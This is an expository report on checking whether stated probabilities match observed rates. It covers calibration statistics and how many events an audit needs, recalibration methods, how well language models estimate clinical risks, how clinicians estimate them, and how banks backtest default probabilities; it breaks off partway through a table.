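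For registry work, the most serious defect of ECE is that it measures gaps in absolute terms. Lane gives the example of a model that states 0.1% when the true figure is 1%, which is wrong by a factor of ten but by less than one percentage point. In the hospital data of Lee and colleagues, where 2.6% of patients died, a model that gave everyone a risk of zero would have an ECE of 0.026. On the same data, Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, had a far better ECE (0.02) than their own model, MedJev (0.29), although MedJev ranked the patients much more accurately (an AUROC of 0.93 against 0.71).

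The Brier score has a similar weakness. In *MIRROR*, Nagarajan and Venkatapathy (2026) tested a model that looks for 14 findings in chest X-rays, most of them uncommon. Its Brier score of 0.045, which looks excellent, is only slightly better than the 0.047 it would get by ignoring the image and always stating how common each finding is.

ECE does not show the direction of the error either, but an auditor can partly infer it by comparing ECE with the difference between the average stated probability and the overall event rate. The two are equal only if the errors in all the bins have the same sign. MedJev's average stated probability exceeded the event rate by 0.286, which equals its ECE to three decimals, so its stated risks were too high in practically every part of the range.

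### What seven deaths can prove

*Predicting the Unpredictable* (Gaba, Blyuss and colleagues, 2026) applies these statistics to surgical risk calculators, using a small sample of 416 women who had surgery for gynaecological cancer at ten hospitals in six countries. Seven of the women died within 30 days. The paper compares full and condensed versions of the researchers' own new calculator, GO SOAR, with four general-purpose calculators. These four include POSSUM, the oldest, from 1991, and P-POSSUM, its 1996 revision.

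| Calculator | Expected deaths | O/E (95% interval) | Slope (95% interval) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POSSUM | 45.5 | 0.15 (0.06–0.32) | 1.18 (0.53–1.95) | 0.85 |
| P-POSSUM | 14.6 | 0.48 (0.19–0.99) | 0.98 (0.36–1.68) | 0.82 |
| GO SOAR, condensed | 6.0 | 1.17 (0.47–2.41) | 0.73 (0.18–1.30) | 0.80 |
| GO SOAR, full | 5.8 | 1.20 (0.48–2.47) | 0.61 (0.09–1.14) | 0.75 |
| SORT | 3.0 | 2.30 (0.93–4.75) | 0.79 (0.12–1.51) | 0.77 |
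| NSQIP | 2.1 | 3.33 (1.34–6.87) | 0.20 (−0.03–0.55) | 0.69 |

Seven deaths are enough to show that POSSUM's probabilities are too high for these patients. A count of seven is compatible with a long-run average between 2.8 and 14.4, far below the 45.5 deaths POSSUM predicted. A z-test also shows this, with z at −6 or lower, because the standard deviation is at most 6.4 deaths. That maximum occurs when every patient has the same risk, which here would be 10.9%.

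The same seven deaths cannot show that GO SOAR is right, because they are also compatible with a true death rate of half, or nearly two and a half times, what the full version states. Gaba and colleagues describe its overall calibration as "near-perfect", but that describes little beyond the point estimate. Its slope of 0.61 may indicate overfitting, which would be unsurprising because they developed GO SOAR on data with only 24 deaths, but the interval for the slope also includes 1.

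Whether SORT significantly underpredicts deaths depends on the statistic. The interval for O/E includes 1, but the interval for the calibration intercept runs from 0.003 to 1.54 and so just excludes 0. Gaba and colleagues count SORT as significantly underpredicting deaths, though they probably could not have done so with one fewer death.

NSQIP had the lowest slope, 0.20. A slope below 1 indicates predictions that are too extreme, as the notes to the paper's table correctly state, but the paper's text wrongly describes NSQIP's probabilities as squeezed into a narrow range. NSQIP also had the lowest (best) Brier score of the six, 0.0164, despite predicting less than a third of the deaths. Giving every woman a risk of 1.7% would have scored 0.0165.

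Complications provide a more informative test, because 112 of the women had at least one. The interval for the condensed version of GO SOAR narrows to 0.83–1.21, which is evidence that its stated risks are about right on average. POSSUM predicted 164 complications, so its stated risks were too high, and its slope of 0.46 (interval 0.29 to 0.64) shows that they were also too extreme.

### How many events an audit needs

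The precision of O/E depends mostly on the number of events and only indirectly on the number of people. The table shows the 95% interval for O/E when the observed and expected numbers are equal, and how many patients would produce each number of deaths if 2.6% die.

| Deaths | Interval for O/E | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.40–2.06 | 270 |
| 30 | 0.67–1.43 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.81–1.22 | 3,850 |
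| 200 | 0.87–1.15 | 7,700 |

The published rules of thumb fall at the lower end of this table. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, resampled a large dataset to see how six published models would perform in smaller studies. They recommend at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 people with the event and 200 without it for a calibration curve. The gynaecological study had 416 women, and at its death rate it would have needed about 5,900 to reach 100 deaths.

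Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, argue that rules of thumb such as 100 or 200 events are only a starting point, because precision also depends on how widely the stated probabilities are spread. Their example is a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, which about 43% did. A reasonably precise estimate of O/E needs 423 patients, while the slope needs 949. Of those 949, 408 would deteriorate, so 100 or 200 events would be too few to estimate the slope. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, also found that calculations based on simulation were more reliable than rules of thumb.

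In a small sample, a perfectly calibrated model can appear badly miscalibrated. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 studies of 100 patients each, with outcomes drawn so that the covid-19 model was perfectly calibrated. Among patients with a stated risk below 5%, the observed risk on the curves ranged from about 0 to 30%. With 949 patients, the curves mostly stayed within a band 5 to 15 percentage points wide. That band is still too wide for an outcome with a base rate of 2.6%, so for rare outcomes the curve is usually the last statistic an auditor can estimate precisely.

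The number of events an auditor needs therefore depends on the claim being tested. If a model predicted many events, an auditor can show that it grossly exaggerated the risk even if none occurred. Zero deaths where a model predicted 45, for example, would be strong evidence that its probabilities were too high. But an auditor who wants to certify a model as accurate has to wait for the events to happen.

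### Correcting the probabilities

If the only fault is that the probabilities are too high or too low overall, one number can repair them. The auditor multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, which amounts to changing the intercept:

factor = odds of the observed rate / odds of the mean stated probability

Suppose the stated risks average 31% and 2.6% of patients die. The odds are 0.026/0.974 = 0.0267 for the observed rate and 0.31/0.69 = 0.449 for the mean stated risk. Dividing the first by the second gives a correction factor of about 0.059. A patient with a stated risk of 60% has odds of 1.5, which the factor reduces to 0.089, or a risk of about 8%. A stated risk of 5% becomes 0.3%.

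This is Bayes' rule with a new prior. It changes the starting point from 31% to 2.6% and leaves the weight of the evidence about each patient unchanged. An auditor needs only the model's average and a registry rate, not any individual's outcome. Working in odds also keeps every result between 0 and 100%, whereas multiplying the probabilities by O/E would give a woman with an NSQIP estimate of 40% a 133% risk of death.

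The factor is approximate because shifting the average risk gives a different result from shifting each patient's risk and then averaging. If all the stated risks are close to 31%, the new average will be close to 2.6%. If half the patients have a stated risk of 2% and half have 60%, the average is also 31%, but the shift changes their risks to 0.1% and 8.2%, which average 4.2%, well above the target. A second shift, from 4.2% to 2.6%, brings the average to the right level and lowers the 60% patients to about 5%. If individual outcomes are available, logistic regression finds the exact shift directly. *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* reports a correction of this kind, known as recalibration-in-the-large, for a model that helps two Kenyan hospitals decide which children to treat first.

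A shift is the right remedy when the cause of the error multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* describes an intensive-care model whose developers deliberately trained it on about as many deaths as survivors, although only 13% of the patients had died. Changing the base rate from 13% to 50% multiplies the odds by between six and seven, so the developers expected the raw probabilities to be too high.

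If the slope is also wrong, the auditor can use Platt scaling, which corrects both:

corrected odds = eᵃ × (stated odds)ᵇ

The regression used to measure the slope fits a and b together. For the patients with stated risks of 2% and 14%, an intercept shift would change nothing, because the predicted total was already right. Platt scaling with a = −1.71 and b = 0.27 turns the 2% into 6% and the 14% into 10%, the rates at which those patients died. Lee and colleagues used this method to cut MedJev's ECE from 0.286 to 0.007.

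Isotonic regression uses no formula and assumes only that the true risk never falls as the stated risk rises. Suppose four groups of equal size have stated risks of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and observed rates of 2%, 6%, 4% and 12%. The two middle rates are in the wrong order, so the method merges those groups, giving corrected risks of 2%, 5%, 5% and 12%. It can follow a curve of any rising shape, but it needs many more events than Platt scaling because with few events it fits the noise. If nobody in the lowest group happened to die, for example, it would give everyone in that group a risk of exactly zero.

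These corrections barely change how patients are ranked. A shift or Platt scaling keeps patients in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. The exception is Platt scaling with a negative slope, which reverses the order and occurs when a model ranks people worse than chance. Isotonic regression can create ties, as it did between the two middle groups, but it never swaps two people. Recalibration therefore can't add information about individuals. If a model can't tell patients apart, the fitted slope will be close to zero and everyone will get roughly the base rate.

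Of the six surgical calculators, POSSUM had by far the worst O/E, but also the highest AUROC and a slope near 1. Its calibration intercept was −2.16, so multiplying the odds by 0.12 would correct the total number of predicted deaths. A woman with a predicted risk of 30% would move to about 5%. With that correction, POSSUM might be the best of the six, but the data can't confirm this because there were only seven deaths and the AUROC intervals overlap heavily.

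A correction should be judged on new data, not the data used to fit it. An intercept fitted to a set of patients makes the ratio of observed to expected events (O/E) equal 1 for those patients by construction, whether or not it works for other patients.

### Local data and drift

A correction that works in one place can fail in another. The developers of the intensive-care model fitted Platt scaling on patients from one Boston hospital. On other patients from that hospital, the slope was between 0.90 and 0.98. Across 205 other American hospitals it was 0.72, so the probabilities were again too extreme, although their overall level was nearly right. A rival model corrected the same way had a better slope across those hospitals, 0.84, but overstated risk, with an intercept of −0.40.

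The same score can overstate risk in one group of patients and understate it in another. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues, 2026) reports that EuroSCORE II, the heart-surgery score, tends to overstate the risk for low-risk patients today. *Performance of predictive scores for in-hospital mortality in surgical infective endocarditis* (Pavia-Velandia, Torres-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 patients in Bogotá who had surgery for an infection of the heart, 21 of whom died. EuroSCORE II understated their risk, with an intercept of 1.16, which means that the odds of death were about three times those stated. Only 2.2% of the patients used to develop the score had an active infection of this kind, and most had planned operations, whereas over half of those in Bogotá had urgent surgery. Lowering the stated risks to correct for the error in low-risk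 patients elsewhere would have made the error in Bogotá worse.

The expected number of deaths depends on the mean stated risk, not the median, so the mean is the right comparison for a hospital's death rate. Bogovic, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *External validation and logistic recalibration of POSSUM and P-POSSUM*, applied P-POSSUM to 194 liver operations in Regensburg. They concluded that it tended to understate the risk of death, because 7.7% of the patients died and the median stated risk was 5.6%. But a few patients had very high risks, which made the mean higher than the median, so P-POSSUM's risks may have been about right, or even too high. With only 15 deaths, the observed rate is also imprecise.

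Even a corrected formula gradually stops matching new records, because surgeons and drugs get better and hospitals start to accept different patients. Magouliotis and colleagues point out that this happens to any fixed model, and that it is why the Society of Thoracic Surgeons periodically re-estimates its heart-surgery calculators. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of European fertility clinics, which now transfer fewer embryos at a time and freeze more of them. These changes can make a formula that predicts live births inaccurate. P-POSSUM was created in 1996 to correct POSSUM, which overstated the risk of death for low-risk patients. Thirty years later, P-POSSUM predicted twice as many deaths as occurred among the women in the gynaecological study, though the type of surgery may account for some of that.

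Both a language model and the patients it assesses can change over time. A correction fitted to one version's probabilities may not suit the next, so the auditor has to refit it after every update. Between updates, the easiest safeguard is to keep a running ratio of observed to expected outcomes (O/E), though this is slow to reveal a change when outcomes are rare. If a model is correct at first and the death rate then falls by a quarter, the shortfall is likely to stand out from chance only after the model has predicted about 60 deaths, which takes some 2,300 patients at a stated risk of 2.6%.

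## How close do AI systems come to observed rates in medicine?

In tests on real patient records, language models have mostly overstated risk, and their worst errors have been on rare outcomes. The most detailed evidence is on MedJev. Its estimates of patients' risk of dying in hospital averaged 31.2%, while 2.6% of those patients died.

### MedJev's twelvefold error

Lee and colleagues released MedJev in October 2026 as an open counterpart to the commercial model Jev. It is small enough to run on a laptop, with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network).

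For each patient, MedJev received a summary of the record as it stood 24 hours after admission, including age, earlier diagnoses, laboratory results and drugs. It was asked whether the patient would die before leaving hospital, and each of the two possible answers had a letter. MedJev does not write a percentage, so the stated risk was the probability it assigned to the letter for "true", after a small fixed adjustment. The stated risk was 86% for an invented patient, an 81-year-old woman in intensive care whose blood pressure was low despite a drug to raise it.

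MedJev ranked patients very well, but its probabilities implied twelve times as many deaths as occurred. Its AUROC was 0.926 (95% interval 0.881 to 0.960), compared with 0.902 for XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data, trained on up to 1,000 of the hospital's own admissions. Chance could explain that difference. Lee and colleagues had adapted MedJev on clinical notes from the same hospital, which may have helped it.

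The error was smaller for more common outcomes. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for five yes-or-no outcomes, along with the ECE of Qwen3.5-9B, the general-purpose model from which MedJev was derived.

| Outcome | Observed rate | Qwen3.5-9B | MedJev | MedJev, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 2.6% | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 20.5% | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
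| Stay longer than 7 days | 22.9% | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Admission, predicted at triage | 37.9% | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Admission, predicted two hours after arrival | 44.9% | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The table covers only five outcomes at one hospital, but both models' errors shrink steadily from top to bottom, as they would if the models' probabilities were too close to 50% whatever the outcome. MedJev did better than Qwen3.5-9B on all five, so its extra training helped, but its estimates for deaths were still far off.

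Platt scaling on local records removed most of the error. Lee and colleagues report that using fifty labelled patients reduced the ECE for deaths to about 0.03, and using more records reduced it to 0.007. However, stating a risk of zero for everyone would give an ECE slightly below 0.03. At this death rate, fifty patients include 1.3 deaths on average, and about a quarter of random samples of fifty include none. These are too few deaths to estimate how much risk to assign to the sickest patients.

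### Confidence in an answer is not a patient's risk

The same model was well calibrated on medical examination questions. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, it answered 73% to 80% correctly, with an ECE between 0.028 and 0.063. A developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem with deaths.

The probability a model gives to an answer measures how far to trust that answer, not how common a condition is. For example, one examination question describes a boy with a learning disability and a particular genetic finding, and asks which physical features he is likely to have. MedJev gave 41% to the correct option, a long face and large ears, and 26% to its second choice. If the model is calibrated, about 41% of the answers it gives with that confidence are right.

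An examination also supplies its own base rate. Exactly one option is correct, so with four or five options each letter is correct about a quarter or a fifth of the time. A hospital record doesn't show how many patients die. MedJev's average predicted risk of death is 31%, which implies a 69% chance of survival. About 97% of patients survive, so the model would look too cautious if "survives" were scored as an examination answer. But its predicted risk of death is twelve times the observed rate.

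A correction fitted to one kind of question does not reliably work on another. When Lee and colleagues adjusted MedJev's confidence using examination questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) on diagnostic puzzles from published case reports rose from 0.071 to 0.112.

Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) had already made the general point, "next-word probability is not pre-test probability", in the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*. Pre-test probability is the chance that a patient has a disease before any test for it. The researchers took the records of 660 hospital patients, of whom 43% had sepsis, 16% an abnormal heart rhythm and 11% heart failure. They asked two models that are now old, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, whether each patient had each disease.

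The token probabilities all fell between 32.3% and 33.7%. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.07 for sepsis and 0.21 to 0.25 for heart failure. It was lower for sepsis only because 33% is closer to the observed sepsis rate of 43% than to the heart failure rate of 11%. The AUROC averaged 0.50, so the token probabilities were no better than chance at distinguishing patients with a condition from those without it.

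Written percentages were no better at ranking, with an average AUROC of 0.51, and their calibration was erratic. Llama3-70B's ECE for heart failure was 0.77, but it fell to 0.01 when the prompt included the patient's sex. An auditor who tried only the second prompt would have reported excellent calibration. The ranking stayed poor, however, so the model had most likely switched to giving almost everyone a figure near 11%.

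Newer small models have the same problem. In *ViSTA*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters on intensive-care patients, 10.9% of whom died in hospital. Before any training on the task, the models' expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.13 to 0.73. The highest error came from the largest model when it received patient records as charts. An error that high means its stated risk of death averaged at least 62%. The researchers note that such probabilities can partly reflect a bias toward one answer label, regardless of the patient. After they trained a small add-on with known outcomes, the largest model's ECE fell to between 0.03 and 0.07.

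### A diabetes screener

A model trained on local outcomes can still overestimate average risk. *DIASENTINEL* (Shueh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs on a hospital's own computers and estimates each patient's chance of developing type 2 diabetes within a year. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, a 2024 model, to predict the disease from health records and took the risk estimates from its token probabilities. The estimates averaged 21.3% across 4,982 patients, but only 6.0% of the patients developed diabetes.

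Platt scaling lowered the average probability to 6.0%. The fitted slope was 1.005, so the correction did little more than multiply everyone's odds by about 0.21, which turns a stated 50% into 17%.

The corrected risks were also close to the observed rates within each of the three risk groups that doctors see on the screen. In the high-risk group, the average stated risk was 11.5%, and 11.7% of patients developed diabetes. The corresponding figures were 4.8% and 5.2% for medium risk, and 2.4% and 2.2% for low risk. The 4,982 patients appear to include those the developers used to set the risk thresholds, so the agreement may look slightly closer than it really is.

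The screener was well calibrated but not very informative. Its AUROC was 0.737, about the same as XGBoost's 0.731. Its Brier score was 0.054, only slightly better than the 0.056 from giving every patient a risk of 6%.

### Larger and newer models

The models discussed so far are small, old or both. Researchers got better results from OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but those tests also have gaps, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

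Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, used hospital notes to build 500 test questions about whether an event such as a blood transfusion, dialysis or death would happen later in the same stay. The answer was yes for about 25% of them. GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.042 and a Brier score of 0.146, well below the 0.200 for always stating the average rate. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b had an ECE of 0.127 and a Brier score of 0.199, barely better than always stating the average rate. Further training on 6,400 similar questions raised gpt-oss-120b to GPT-5's level. The three researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs and used its software for that training.

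GPT-5's result is encouraging, but the 500 test questions cover only about fifty hospital stays. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the questions, nearly ten for each stay. With 500 questions, even a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of about 0.04 by chance. And because the questions mix many kinds of event, GPT-5 could overstate the risk of death and understate the chance of a transfusion without much effect on the overall ECE.

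*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of a single outcome. The patients had bled around the brain from a burst artery. Some such patients lose the blood supply to part of the brain in the following two weeks, which is called delayed cerebral ischaemia. This happened to 60 of the 201 patients in the main analysis (29.9%).

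The researchers pasted each patient's data into ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5 Thinking, and asked for a percentage. They did this with the data available on day 1, up to day 3 and up to day 5, starting a new conversation each time. Two intensive-care specialists with 14 and 16 years' experience assessed the same data.

| Data up to | GPT-5.5 AUROC | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
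| Day 1 | 0.703 | −0.04 | 0.81 |
| Day 3 | 0.709 | −0.24 | 0.90 |
| Day 5 | 0.747 | −0.35 | 0.97 |

The specialists' AUROCs ranged from 0.712 to 0.764, so the model ranked patients about as well as they did. Calibration can't be compared fairly because the specialists chose one of four broad ranges instead of a percentage. The model's stated risks were about right on day 1 and somewhat too high by day 5. An intercept of −0.35 means that a stated 40% corresponds to a true risk of about 32%, which is a far smaller error than MedJev's.

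By day 5, 16 of the 60 patients who developed the complication already had signs of it on record, so the model may have been recognising it in those cases instead of predicting it. Of the remaining 185 patients, 23.8% went on to develop it. The overstatement would probably be larger for these patients, who are the ones for whom a forecast is still useful.

With the day-5 data, GPT-5.5 rated only 3.3% of the patients who developed the complication as low risk. Across the three time points, one specialist rated 12–15% of these patients as low risk and the other 17–23%. But GPT-5.5 also rated fewer of the unaffected patients as low risk, 31% compared with about 53% for the specialists, which would mean more scans and closer monitoring for people who did not need them.

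Ay and colleagues also asked the model how confident it was in each risk estimate. Its confidence averaged about 74% when its prediction was right and 73% when it was wrong, so a doctor would learn little from it about whether to trust a given prediction. About a quarter of the model's high-confidence predictions were wrong.

*Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's predicted survival curves with the records of patients with five types of cancer in each of two American datasets. The average predicted curves stayed close to observed survival for about three years in one dataset and five in the other. After that, predicted survival was too low for nearly every type of cancer, and the gap widened with time.

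The language model was weaker on individual patients. For prostate cancer in one dataset, its predictions put pairs of patients in the right order 75% of the time, against 82% for a statistical model that the researchers had trained on the same kind of data. They also checked whether the full range of predictions was calibrated. If it was, a tenth of patients, for example, would die before the point at which the language model gave them a 10% chance of having died. The language model failed this test for most cancers. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* reports in its results that it failed for every cancer in both datasets, but the discussion makes exceptions of colorectal and prostate cancer in one of them.

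This evidence on larger models has two limits. First, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were tested on outcomes with rates of 25% and 30%. A model can overstate an average risk of 30% by a factor of at most 3.3, but it can overstate one of 2.6% by a factor of up to 38. Good results on common outcomes therefore don't show that these models would avoid MedJev's error on hospital deaths. Second, the models had detailed hospital data, which patients seldom have. GPT-5 received doctors' and nurses' notes. Ay and colleagues used the ordinary ChatGPT website, but they entered scan scores and laboratory values in a fixed format. A relative who types a few sentences might get a quite different number.

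Ay and colleagues followed TRIPOD-LLM, a guideline for reporting prediction studies that use language models, and took account of TRIPOD+AI, which covers prediction models in general. Guidelines for language-model studies emphasise settling the model version, prompt and output format in advance. Ay and colleagues also report the calibration intercept and slope for each time point, so readers can see which way the stated risks were wrong. Such detail is still uncommon. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *CURA* that the vast majority of studies of clinical language models concentrate on ranking, with little attention to calibration.

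### Doctors overestimate too

The clinicians whom a model might advise also misjudge probabilities. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 2018 and 2019. Respondents read descriptions of four ordinary patients and estimated the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. In a fifth question, they estimated the probabilities that followed from made-up figures for a test. An expert panel worked out the right answers from published evidence. The clinicians typically overestimated the probability of disease by a factor of two to ten.

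In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the same five cases 100 times each. They did this in October 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model. The table compares GPT-4's median answers with the clinicians'.

| Case | Evidence | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before X-ray | 25–42% | 72% | 80% |
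| Pneumonia, after positive X-ray | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer, before mammogram | 0.2–0.3% | 1–2% | 5% |
| Breast cancer, after positive mammogram | 3–9% | 8% | 50% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, before stress test | 1–4% | 3% | 10% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, after positive stress test | 2–11% | 69% | 70% |
| Urinary infection, before urine culture | 0–1% | 26% | 20% |
| Urinary infection, after positive culture | 0–8% | 90% | 80% |
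| Made-up disease, after positive test | 2% | 2% | 95% |

(The paper gives GPT-4's median for breast cancer before the mammogram as 1% but the middle half of its answers as 2%, so the table shows both.)

In every case, GPT-4's probability estimates had a smaller average error than the clinicians' both before testing and after a negative result, partly because its answers were more consistent. When estimating the probability of urinary infection before the test, GPT-4's median answer was further from the truth than the clinicians', but its average error was smaller because its answers varied little, while some clinicians gave very high ones.

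When the question about the made-up disease supplied all the numbers, GPT-4 correctly calculated the probability after a positive result. After a positive stress test, it raised its estimate far too much, from 3% to 69%. That increase implies a likelihood ratio of about 72, but the published evidence supports a ratio between 2.0 and 2.7. The clinicians made a similar mistake, with a typical implied ratio of 21.

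GPT-4's good answer for mammography came partly from two errors that cancelled each other. Its starting probability of 1% or 2% was several times too high, and it then gave the positive result a likelihood ratio of only about 4 to 9, when the evidence supports 13 to 33. An auditor who checked only the final answer of 8% would have missed both.

Five cases are too few to measure calibration, and GPT-4 is several generations old. The comparison still matters for how people judge newer systems, because a model can be "better than doctors" and still give a probability of 72% where the evidence supports no more than 42%.

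### What a wrong risk does at a treatment threshold

People act on these numbers. In the survey by Morgan and colleagues, 78% of the clinicians would have treated a woman for poor blood supply to the heart after a positive stress test, although her chance of having it, based on the evidence, was at most 11%. And 71% would have prescribed antibiotics for a man with a positive urine culture but no pain or difficulty urinating.

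Guidelines often use a risk threshold to decide who should be treated. *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) examines the new American guidelines on statins, which lower cholesterol. The main threshold is a 5% risk of heart attack or stroke within ten years, and a second tier of recommendations starts at 3%.

Suppose 1,000 people each have a true ten-year risk of 2.5%, and a statin would prevent a quarter of their heart attacks and strokes (a round figure for the example). Without treatment, 25 of them would have a heart attack or stroke, and treating everybody would prevent about 6 of these. If a model states each person's risk as 7.5%, all 1,000 cross the 5% threshold, and their doctors expect to prevent about 19. In fact, 160 people take the drug for ten years for each heart attack or stroke prevented, rather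 than the 53 their doctors expect. They bear its cost and side effects for half the benefit that people exactly at the threshold would get. If instead the true risk is 7.5% and the model states 2.5%, nobody reaches either threshold, and about 19 preventable heart attacks and strokes happen.

Established calculators can fail in the same way. *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that the pooled cohort equations, which American guidelines had used for years, overstated risk by a factor of 1.7 in a test group of 1,974 people. The 2026 guidelines replaced them with PREVENT, a newer set of equations that generally gives lower risks. Diao and colleagues found a median ten-year risk of 6.0% with the old equations and 2.5% with the new ones, though part of the gap is because only PREVENT covers people in their thirties.

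The guideline writers lowered the main threshold from 7.5% to 5% at the same time. Diao and colleagues estimate that changing the equations alone would have removed 10.4 million adults from the group taking or advised to take a statin. The lower threshold brought back 7.4 million of them. A threshold therefore suits only the calculator it was chosen for, and a chatbot's estimate of 6% may not correspond to either set of equations.

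Shueh and colleagues' diabetes screener labels a patient high-risk when the corrected probability reaches 5.6%, which corresponds to about 22% on the model's uncorrected scale. A hospital could easily apply the 5.6% cut-off to the uncorrected probabilities by mistake, and it would then label everyone with a corrected risk above 1.2% as high-risk. The average corrected risk in the low-risk group is 2.4%, so this would include many of the patients the screener is supposed to reassure.

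## How are credit and insurance probabilities checked?

Banks compare their stated probabilities of default with outcomes every year, because regulators let many of them use their own estimates to work out how much capital they need. A bank that understates the chance of default holds too little capital against losses. Under the international Basel rules, the probability covers one year, and a borrower defaults when a material payment is more than 90 days late or when the bank thinks full repayment is unlikely.

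### Testing one rating grade

Banks sort borrowers into rating grades and state one probability of default for each grade. A year later they divide the number of defaults by the number of borrowers who were in the grade at the start. Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data*, describe the usual way to compare the two figures, the binomial test. A grade with n borrowers and a stated probability p fails if its default rate reaches this threshold:

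threshold = p + 1.645 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With a factor of 1.645, a correctly rated grade has about a 5% chance of failing the test. The test checks only for probabilities that are too low, which are the ones that worry supervisors.

Suppose a grade has 1,000 loans with a stated default probability of 2%, and 31 default. The expected number is 20, with a standard deviation of 4.4, so the threshold is 2.73%, or about 27 defaults, and the grade fails. If the 2% were right and the loans defaulted independently, 31 or more would default in only about 1.3% of years. The Jeffreys test, a similar test that the European Central Bank uses, gives about 1%.

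As with the z-test, a failure in a large grade may reflect only a small error. Casellina and colleagues describe a real grade, holding about €29 billion of loans, in which 166 of 9,493 borrowers (1.75%) defaulted, against a stated default probability of 1.54%. The grade failed the test, but they calculate that it would have passed with about four fewer defaults. A bank that tests twenty correctly rated grades should also expect one to fail by chance.

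### Defaults that come together

The binomial test assumes that borrowers default independently, but defaults cluster in recessions. Suppose one year in five is a recession in which 4% of the loans in the grade default, and 1.5% default in other years. The average is exactly 2%, so the stated probability of 2% is right, yet the grade will fail the test in almost every recession.

Bank regulators use a simple model of this effect. Each borrower's financial health depends partly on the economy, which all borrowers share, and partly on the borrower's own luck, and the borrower defaults if it falls below a cut-off. The *asset correlation*, ρ, measures how closely the health of any two borrowers moves together. For a large grade the threshold becomes:

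threshold = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) + 1.645√ρ) / √(1 − ρ))

Here Φ turns a value on the standard bell curve into the probability of falling below it, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. For the 2% grade, Φ⁻¹(p) is −2.054. With an asset correlation of 5%, the expression in the outer brackets is (−2.054 + 0.368) / 0.975 = −1.730, which gives a threshold of 4.2%, or 42 defaults. The exact figure for 1,000 loans is a little higher. The grade now passes comfortably, since 31 or more defaults would occur in about one year in six under this model.

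Casellina and colleagues simulated how often the ordinary binomial test rejects a grade whose stated default probability is correct. With a stated probability of 5% and an asset correlation of 5%, the test wrongly rejected the grade 27% of the time with 1,000 borrowers and 37% with 10,000. The problem is worse with more borrowers because a larger grade averages out individual luck but not the state of the economy. Bad years also tend to follow one another, which further raises the limit on how many defaults the test should allow. In one example, with 200 borrowers at 5%, the limit was 15 defaults if borrowers defaulted independently, 20 with an asset correlation of 5%, and 27 when economic conditions also persisted strongly from year to year.

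Raising the threshold makes the test miss more real errors. If the true long-run risk in the 2% grade were 3%, the corrected test would detect the error in only about one year in five. *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005), a set of papers for the Basel Committee, concluded that no really powerful test of calibration was available, and that correlation might make one impossible.

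The choice of correlation affects whether real banks' rating grades pass the test. Casellina and colleagues tested 2,250 yearly results for rating grades at 45 European banks, covering loans to small and medium-sized companies between 2017 and 2024. When they assumed that defaults were independent, the grades that failed held 16.7% of the money lent. When they assumed an asset correlation of 5% to 10% and strong persistence, the share was between 2.9% and 3.5%. They took these correlations from earlier research because eight years of data was too little to estimate them.

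Overall, the banks' stated probabilities were about 1.5 times the observed default rates, partly because banks add a safety margin. This margin is prudent when the probability determines a capital reserve, but it would be an error in a probability given to a borrower. An auditor of an AI system should therefore test for probabilities that are too high as well as too low.

### This year's rate and the long-run average

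A default probability can refer to the coming year, given the current economy, or to an average year. Bankers call the first kind *point-in-time* and use *through-the-cycle* for ratings that stay steady as the economy changes. Suppose the grade with 31 defaults this year has 1,000 loans each year and has had 200 defaults in ten years, an average of 20 a year.

| Stated probability | Expected this year | O/E this year | Expected over ten years | O/E over ten years |
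|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 1.55 | 200 | 1.00 |
| 3% | 30 | 1.03 | 300 | 0.67 |

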